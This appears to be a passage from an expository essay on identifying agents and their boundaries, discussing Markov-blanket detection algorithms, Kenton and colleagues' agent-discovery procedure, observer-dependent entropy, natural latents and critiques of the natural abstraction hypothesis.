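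The Lorenz attractor is harder to interpret. It is a chaotic system in which a single point circles one of two centres and occasionally switches to the other. The algorithm labelled the point as "object" near one centre, "environment" near the other and "boundary" during the switch. Because there is only one moving point, these labels distinguish phases in time rather than separate things. Beck and Ramstead suggest reading the result as a single object that changes identity.

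The last test used Particle Lenia, a simulation in which particles attract and repel each other and gather into something like a cell. Beck and Ramstead allowed the algorithm up to 11 objects, and it used five: the initial disordered soup, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. Two of these are stages of the same membrane and two are stages of the same nucleus, so the algorithm again mixed objects with phases. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing from one object to another.

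### What the user has to assume

The algorithm removes the need to draw a boundary by hand, but its user still makes choices that affect the result. They decide what the elements are and what to measure at each one. They also set the number of objects, the number of roles and the number of summary variables in each group. Some of these numbers work more like upper limits, because the score penalizes unnecessary complexity. For the fuse, Beck and Ramstead allowed 12 summary variables and 12 roles, and the fitted model used about six of the variables and about seven of the roles.

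The assumption that the summary variables change linearly is more restrictive. The algorithm treats any nonlinear behaviour as noise, which makes the system look more random than it is. The tested version also assumes that the labels' probabilities of changing don't depend on the summary variables. Without new measurements to correct them, the labels soon give no information about where the flame is. In the more general form of the model, the boundary's state would help determine how the labels change, but this makes the model harder to fit.

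For these reasons, Beck and Ramstead warn that the algorithm can't be relied on for prediction. This weakness is significant because they justify labelling something as an object by saying that good labels help with prediction. They also fitted each model to the whole data set and judged the labels largely by whether they made sense to a human observer. The tests therefore show that the algorithm can recover boundaries people already recognise, but they don't yet show that its boundaries are better for forecasting than others.

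### A cup and its user

*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) adapts the algorithm to product design. A designer wants a boundary that makes the product work, which may not be the one that best fits the data. Possati therefore subtracts a penalty from the score when the boundary fails to meet the designer's requirements, such as keeping the outside of an espresso cup between 40 and 55 °C.

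The tests use simulated cups, each divided into 30 elements from top to bottom, with seven measurements per element, including temperature, heat flow and wall thickness. In one test, Possati kept the data for a tea cup fixed and raised the required outside temperature from 25 to 80 °C in small steps. The boundary contained two elements at every required temperature up to about 76 °C and 11 at 80 °C, which is close to the cup's actual outside temperature of 83 °C.

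Another test used data in which all 30 elements were almost identical. The boundary had six elements in all five runs with the requirements for an espresso cup, and three with those for a travel mug. Possati concludes that requirements can determine what type of object something is when the data do not. A more modest interpretation is that these data contained no boundary, so the one found came from the penalty.

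The program also greatly simplifies the method. It assigns elements to the boundary by comparing their average measurements over time and adding the penalty, so it doesn't check whether the boundary screens off the inside of the cup from the outside. It also keeps the labels fixed for the whole simulation. This is reasonable for a cup, but it means the tests don't cover agents that move.

Possati describes the cup as inert because its boundary has no active states. The user's hand has sensory states, such as skin temperature, and active states, such as the force of its grip. This difference is part of Possati's description, and the program doesn't detect it. He proposes finding the hand's boundary from measurements of grip, skin temperature and muscle activity, but the demonstration assumes three users, who prefer outside temperatures of 34, 47 and 62 °C. The tea cup, at about 83 °C, was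 the best match for all three.

### Whether these methods find agents

Dynamic blanket detection finds objects, and sometimes phases of objects, but it doesn't identify which of them are agents. Beck and Ramstead mostly write about "objects" and "things", and they don't claim that the labels have any metaphysical significance. *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* gives a rock as an example of something with reasonably clear boundaries that isn't sensibly described as an agent.

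A detected boundary could still be a useful first step. Beck and Ramstead show that if the boundary divides into a sensory part o and an active part a, one can calculate the object's policy from the boundary's history:

p(aₜ | all values of o before t)

However, their algorithm fits the boundary as a single group of variables that can influence both sides and be influenced by both, so it doesn't make this division or meet Demski's demand for a distinction between input and output. With only one object, the model also treats the inside and the environment symmetrically, so swapping the labels S and Z, along with their summary variables, gives an equally good fit.

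Knowing the policy wouldn't be enough either. A flame's future depends on the fuel and oxygen at its edge, much as the walker's next step depends on the colour beside it, but few people would call a flame an agent. From enough runs, an observer could learn that the walker goes right on green and left on red, but they would still need another test to decide whether it is trying to get anywhere.

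## Whether the choice of variables presupposes an ontology

An ontology is the set of variables and objects in which a model describes the world. Every method so far for drawing an agent's boundary has started from an ontology, whether its elements were the cells of a grid, logic gates or points along a fuse. If somebody has to choose those elements first, the boundary may reflect that choice more than it reflects the agent.

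One version of this worry is that the boundary depends on the describer's variables, and the other is that it depends on the agent's own variables, meaning the distinctions the agent makes.

Suppose a botanist photographs two yellow flowers with an ordinary camera and can't tell them apart. A bee flies to the first flower nine times in ten, because its petals have a pattern that shows only in ultraviolet light. The flowers are identical in the botanist's variables, even though the bee sees a difference between them and acts on it.

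The botanist can discover that his list is missing something by swapping the flowers. The bee follows the first flower to its new place, so it must be responding to something that isn't on the list. This is leakage, and an ultraviolet camera would remove it. So a describer who starts with the wrong variables can replace them, at least when the agent is as easy to pick out as a bee.

When we don't yet know what the agent is, there seems to be a circle:

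1. An agent's observations are the summaries of its environment that are relevant to it.
2. What is relevant to an agent depends on its sensors and its goals.
3. We can identify its sensors and goals only after we have separated the agent from its environment.
4. To separate them, we look for a boundary that only actions and observations cross, so we already need the observations from step 1.

Bees, for example, dance to tell other bees where to find food. If the agent is a single bee, the other bees' dances are among its observations. If the agent is the hive, the dances are internal and it observes the flowers. We therefore have to choose between the bee and the hive before we can list the observations, even though the list was supposed to help us choose.

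Even with formal notation, people still have to choose what the symbols refer to. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* describes a workshop at which mathematicians went through a colleague's talk symbol by symbol and found that each had been translating the symbols into different mathematical objects. It recommends agreeing on what "system" and "interface" mean before discussing boundaries. Its proposed definitions give every system an interface, so they assume the boundary from the start.

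### Agents that appear and disappear with the variables

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. It gives a procedure for finding agents by experiment, but the procedure works only on variables that somebody has already chosen.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four the mouse slides the opposite way. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

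The model has three variables: the direction the mouse chooses, the square it ends up in, and whether it gets the cheese. The experimenter changes how one of them depends on the others, gives the mouse time to learn about the change, and checks whether it now chooses differently:

- If the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse switches to choosing left.
- If the ice makes the mouse slide the wrong way three times in four, it also switches to left.
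- If the experimenter puts the mouse in a random square whatever it chooses, it stops responding to changes in where the cheese is.
- If the experimenter hands out cheese at random wherever the mouse ends up, it stops responding to changes in the ice.

The procedure classifies the direction as a decision and the cheese as its goal. The square is neither, because the mouse responds to the ice only when its position affects whether it gets the cheese.

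Kenton and colleagues then point out what happens if the model leaves something out. If a decision is missing, the variables it directly affects take over its label. If a goal is missing, the variables that directly affect it become the goals. For the mouse, these rules give the following results:

| Variables in the model | What the procedure finds |
|---|---|
| Direction, square, cheese | An agent that chooses a direction to get cheese |
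| Direction, square | An agent that chooses a direction to reach a square |
| Square, cheese | An agent that chooses a square to get cheese |
| Direction | No agent |

The procedure finds no agent in the last row because it identifies a decision only by how that decision responds to changes in its effects, and the model contains no effects. The mouse is the same in every row. Kenton and colleagues conclude that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on a frame, as Abel and colleagues later argued about agency in general. Kenton and colleagues also warn that how coarse the variables are may affect whether the procedure finds an agent.

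The result also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent by this definition. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

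Choosing the variables first doesn't make every description correct. Kenton and colleagues consider a learning program with two parts, a critic that predicts the reward for each action and an actor that acts on those predictions. A detailed model contains two agents with different goals. A coarser model leaves out the critic and contains one agent that acts to get reward. They accept both models but reject a third, in which the critic is the only agent and the actor is just a mechanism, because it implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. The experiments rule this model out, since the actor adapts too.

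To guarantee that the procedure gives a correct result, Kenton and colleagues assume that agents always choose optimally and that the experimenter can alter every mechanism at will. The procedure also merges agents that share a goal, so it would treat Ana and Ben, the two defenders in the earlier game, as a single agent.

### Entropy, pressure and the observer

Physicists have long had a similar argument about entropy, which roughly measures how many microstates are compatible with the values of the summary variables. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, report that E. T. Jaynes considered entropy purely subjective, a measure of what a person doesn't know about the molecules. Jaynes linked it in particular to the variables an experimenter controls.

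For example, a partition divides a one-litre box at 300 K and one atmosphere into two equal halves. One half contains argon-40 and the other contains argon-36, a lighter isotope. Someone removes the partition. For an experimenter who can't distinguish the isotopes, nothing has changed, including the entropy. Another experimenter has a membrane that lets only one isotope through. For her, the gases have mixed and the entropy has risen by about 0.23 joules per kelvin. She has also lost the chance to extract up to 70 joules of work by letting each gas push on a membrane as it spread.

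Shalizi and Moore object that if entropy were only ignorance, an ice cube would melt because somebody had become ignorant enough of it. This is a good objection to the claim that entropy is purely subjective, but it doesn't apply to the argon example. The 70 joules depend on which membranes the experimenter has, but are a physical fact once the membranes are specified.

Martín Soto, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument about pressure in a published conversation with Wentworth. Pressure is one way of grouping the microstates of a gas, but even the 16 microstates of the box with four molecules can be grouped in more than ten billion ways. Soto suggested that pressure seems natural to people because they care about large-scale patterns. Someone who cared only about the position of one molecule would group the microstates by that position, and could learn nothing about it from the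 pressure.

Wentworth replied that observers can't freely choose which groupings to track. Collisions quickly magnify the errors of any real instrument, so no observer can predict where the molecule will be a while from now better than one who knows only the pressure, volume and temperature. He mentioned one exception, an observer who wants only the tenth binary digit of the molecule's position. No available measurement improves on a guess in that case, so the observer doesn't need a summary.

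Both seem to be right. The best forecast for the molecule is that it could be anywhere in the container, and this forecast uses the volume but not the pressure. But an observer interested in that molecule doesn't get a rival set of useful variables, because nothing else the observer can measure would improve the forecast.

Soto then restated his point in terms of sensors. Observers start with the distinctions their sensors can make and can only throw information away, so a creature with different sensors may end up with different summaries. Wentworth agreed but added that some goals reward general intelligence. If players learn how to win a game only near the end, they benefit from collecting information and general-purpose tools early. He expects agents shaped by goals like this to be able to pick up almost any natural variable when they need it. People can't see infrared light, for instance,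 but they have built thermal cameras.

This reply applies more to the describer than to simple agents. A botanist can build an ultraviolet camera to find out what a bee responds to, but the bee has no such way to find out what the botanist sees. We therefore have to discover a bee's observations by studying bees, just as Mattingly and colleagues had to measure what *E. coli* retains. Soto considers it an open question how far even capable agents' variables converge.

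### Subjective questions with objective answers

Shalizi and Moore argue that good summary variables are partly subjective and partly objective. Their method starts with what an observer can measure and wants to predict. The observer records histories of these measurements and groups together histories that give the same predictions, as in Rosas and colleagues' test of whether software is self-contained. These groups, called causal states, are the new summary variables.

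Shalizi and Moore show that the causal states are closed and predict the original measurements as well as the full history does. The causal states are also the coarsest grouping that predicts this well, and they are unique apart from cases with probability zero.

The method can add variables to the observer's list or remove distinctions from it. A steel needle with no magnetic field around it may be magnetised in either direction, depending on its history. Someone who measures only the field therefore has to know the history or add the needle's magnetisation to the list. In some liquid crystals, the rod-shaped molecules have no front or back. An observer who records which way they point, as if they were arrows, will get one of two opposite directions at random, so the method merges the two.

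Once the observer has chosen the initial variables, the physics determines everything else. But Shalizi and Moore stress that "Nature has no preferred questions." A fluid description of a gas gives the density at every point, while a thermodynamic description of the same gas gives only its totals. Both can be closed, and they coexist because observers use them to answer different questions.

The same is true of agents. Suppose one person wants to predict the speed of a car and another wants to predict the temperature of the driver's seat. The first needs to know the colour of the traffic light and whether the driver is awake. The second can treat the driver as a heater with an output of about 100 watts. Both can find a closed set of variables, and the method gives no reason to prefer the set in which the driver looks like an agent.

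We can compare questions by how efficiently their variables predict their own future. For a cubic centimetre of argon, Shalizi and Moore calculate that 87% of the information in the gas's energy helps to predict its energy a millisecond later. For the microstate, the share is only 50%, even over a nanosecond. This measure favours energy over the microstate, but it would probably also favour seat temperature over the driver's decisions. Shalizi and Moore also do not explain why temperature is a good variable for almost everything, when most other summaries are useful only for particular materials.

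### A person or a person with a phone

In another exchange with Wentworth, a critic asked where a person's wants are, and argued that too many descriptions of the person would work well. If we look for parts of the world that a model of an agent predicts surprisingly well, we will find the human, but also the human together with their phone, and the human at slightly finer or coarser levels of detail. The critic thought that picking the description with the most predictive power would give the wrong answer.

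Wentworth answered that a good set of variables must be closed as well as predictive, meaning that their current values are enough to predict their later ones. The density and momentum in each cell of a fluid are an example. If we also track how lopsided the distribution of molecular speeds is, we may need still more statistics to predict that, and if we drop the density in some cells, we can no longer predict their neighbours. He expected closure to leave one natural level at which humans are agents with wants, with few alternatives nearby. This was a prediction about his own research programme, which he had not proved at the time.

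Closure limits how detailed the description can be, but it seems to be a weaker answer to the half of the objection about where the boundary goes. The fluid example gives no reason to put the boundary in one place instead of another. Density and momentum are good variables everywhere in a pipe of moving air, and we can draw an imaginary line across the pipe anywhere and record what crosses it.

Suppose a friend sends the message "Meet me at six" and the person walks to the station. If the phone is outside the boundary, the observation is the text on the screen. If the phone is inside, the observation is the radio signal that carries the text. Both models predict the walk equally well, and the message is the same length in each. A boundary through the middle of the phone's processor would be much worse, because a huge number of signals would cross it. These comparisons rule out most other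 boundaries, but neither of the critic's two candidates.

### What two ontologies have to share

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study when two observers with different ontologies must still have a variable in common. Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of everything they might observe in two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains these observations with a latent variable, something they don't observe directly. Alice's latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

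1. Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
2. Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

If Bob's latent variable satisfies mediation, then Alice's natural latent Λ is a function of it, however strange Bob's ontology is otherwise. Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ share no further information once Bob's variable is known, so his variable must contain all the information they share. That includes Λ, because X₁ and X₂ each reveal it.

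Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could choose X₁ as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, and he could choose X₂ for the same reason. If Alice's variable has to be a function of whatever Bob chooses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

For example, suppose the warm-or-cold room has 15 thermometers on each of two walls. As before, each is correct nine times in ten, with independent errors. The state of the room satisfies mediation exactly. It satisfies redundancy almost exactly, because reading one wall leaves only about 0.0002 bits of uncertainty about the room. The theorem still applies when the conditions hold only approximately. The uncertainty about Alice's variable given Bob's is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy, or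 about 0.0004 bits here. With only one thermometer on each wall, the bound would be 0.94 bits, which guarantees almost nothing because the variable contains only one bit.

Suppose Bob distinguishes four states of the room: warm from the sun, warm from the heating, cold and damp, and cold and dry. To explain why the walls agree, his variable must specify whether the room is warm, and it does. But the thermometers don't show whether the warmth comes from the sun or the heating, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that Alice makes that distinction. Only the part of Bob's ontology that both walls reveal is guaranteed to translate into Alice's.

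The guarantee doesn't apply if no natural latent exists. An exact one exists only when X₁ and X₂ each determine the same quantity and are independent once it is known. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting cases in practice to be approximate, such as the temperature of a gas, which we can estimate from any reasonably large part of the gas.

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide their observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, and a different division can give a different latent. For example, two such rooms might have independent temperatures, with thermometers on the north and south walls of each. If X₁ is the readings from the north walls and X₂ the readings from the south walls, the natural latent is the state of both rooms. If X₁ is all the readings from the first room and X₂ all the readings from the second, they share no information, so the natural latent is a constant.

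To apply the theorem to an agent's boundary, we could let X₁ be the agent's side and X₂ the environment's. Two describers who had already agreed on the boundary would then have to agree on any natural latent across it. But the theorem doesn't determine where to draw the boundary. It also assumes that Alice and Bob already exist as reasoners with observations and probabilities.

### Critics of natural abstraction

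Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide variety of minds will converge on the same summaries of the world. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when minds do converge, it is almost entirely because they already have similar sensors, surroundings, physical limits and goals. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", and a tarantula won't form the concept "Bulgaria" even if it is exposed to history lectures.

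The essay's best example compares two programs that differ only in their goals. Both play a game on a board of 6 × 6 black or white pixels, where they can see the whole board, move a cursor and flip the pixel under it. The first program scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. The second scores points for white pixels around the edge and black ones in the middle. If both programs have to be short, the first will probably use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second will probably use "edge" and "middle".

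The two programs have different target colours for 18 of the 36 pixels. If the cursor is on a white pixel in the top row, the first program flips it and the second leaves it alone. So even with identical sensors and surroundings, the programs group the states of the board differently and, by the causal test, have different observations.

One defender of the hypothesis replies that the environment contains a definite, discrete set of natural abstractions. He argues that highly capable agents will use nearly all of them, because reasoning without them is either wrong or enormously inefficient, while weaker agents will use only some. He accepts that the hypothesis would be false if agents with different goals failed to converge on the same abstractions when their goals and surroundings rewarded general capabilities and they developed those capabilities.

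The pixel game doesn't meet that condition, since neither program needs general capabilities. It also starts from a random board. If the colours of the pixels are independent, no part of the board carries information about any other, and the only natural latent between two parts is a constant. The result is therefore consistent with Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, and it shows how much goals matter when the environment has nothing for observers to converge on.

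Another commenter imagines both programs playing on the same board. To predict the second program's moves, the first must now learn about the edge and the middle, so these become features of its environment. The commenter concludes that what counts as natural depends on whether "nature" includes the players. The circularity then returns, because we have to know which parts of the world are agents before we can say which abstractions their environment contains.

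Wentworth and Lorell offer some evidence of convergence. They point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have found most of the likely meanings before hearing the words. They also cite findings that different neural networks develop similar internal representations. But babies have much the same brains and senses as the adults who teach them, and many neural networks learn from similar data. The critic thinks this kind of similarity explains the convergence, so neither case settles the dispute.

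### Making the cut and the summaries fit each other

Circular definitions aren't always a problem. The equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 4 each define x in terms of y, but together they have exactly one solution, x = 7 and y = 3. We could likewise look for a cut and a set of summaries that fit each other, instead of defining one before the other. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm similarly alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the summary variables.

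The causal test weakens step 2 of the circle, because we can use it to find the observations that go with a cut without knowing anything about goals. Beer did this for the glider, which has no obvious goals. So for any proposed cut, we can work out the actions and observations and then check how long the list is.

A system of equations can also have many solutions, however, and this one does. Suppose a person looks at the thermometer in the warm-or-cold room and turns on a fan whenever it displays "warm". The fan cools the room, the room affects the thermometer, and the thermometer affects the person. If each part directly influences only the next, there are six ways to divide the three parts into an inside and an outside, with the fan's state counting as part of the person's:

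| Inside the boundary | Observation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Person | What the thermometer displays | Whether the fan is on |
| Person and thermometer | Whether the room is warm | Whether the fan is on |
| Person and room | What the thermometer displays | Whether the room is warm |
| Thermometer | Whether the room is warm | What the thermometer displays |
| Room | Whether the fan is on | Whether the room is warm |
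| Room and thermometer | Whether the fan is on | What the thermometer displays |

Every row has a well-defined one-bit observation and one-bit action, with no leakage. The room observes the fan and acts on the thermometer, and by these standards it is as good an agent as the person.

Kenton and colleagues' definition can narrow the list. If someone replaces the fan with a heater, the person will soon learn to switch it on when the room is cold instead of when it is warm. The thermometer won't change how it responds to the room. The room will warm up when the heater is on, whatever effect this has on the thermometer. Only the person adapts, so the definition rules out the three rows without the person, but it doesn't distinguish between the other three.

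López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue in *A Matter of Time* that if we call something an agent whenever an observer can identify a state it seems to prefer, we can't distinguish an organism's own goals from functions that somebody else has given it. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all keep themselves in a stable condition, but the cell also rebuilds the structures that make this possible. On their stricter account, an agent must also anticipate what may happen and adjust how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly.

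This condition seems to favour the first row, because the person's body maintains and repairs itself, while the thermometer and the room don't depend on that process. But it is a substantial claim about what agents are, and it doesn't follow from the requirement that the cut and the summaries fit. Someone who wants to know how well the person can control the temperature may reasonably prefer the second row, in which a faulty thermometer is a fault in the agent.

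Even a unique solution might not last, because the system may change its variables. López-Díaz and Gershenson call a system open-ended if it can rebuild the variables and measurements on which its future survival depends. If the person in the room buys a humidity meter and starts opening a window when the air is damp, humidity becomes an observation and the window becomes part of an action.
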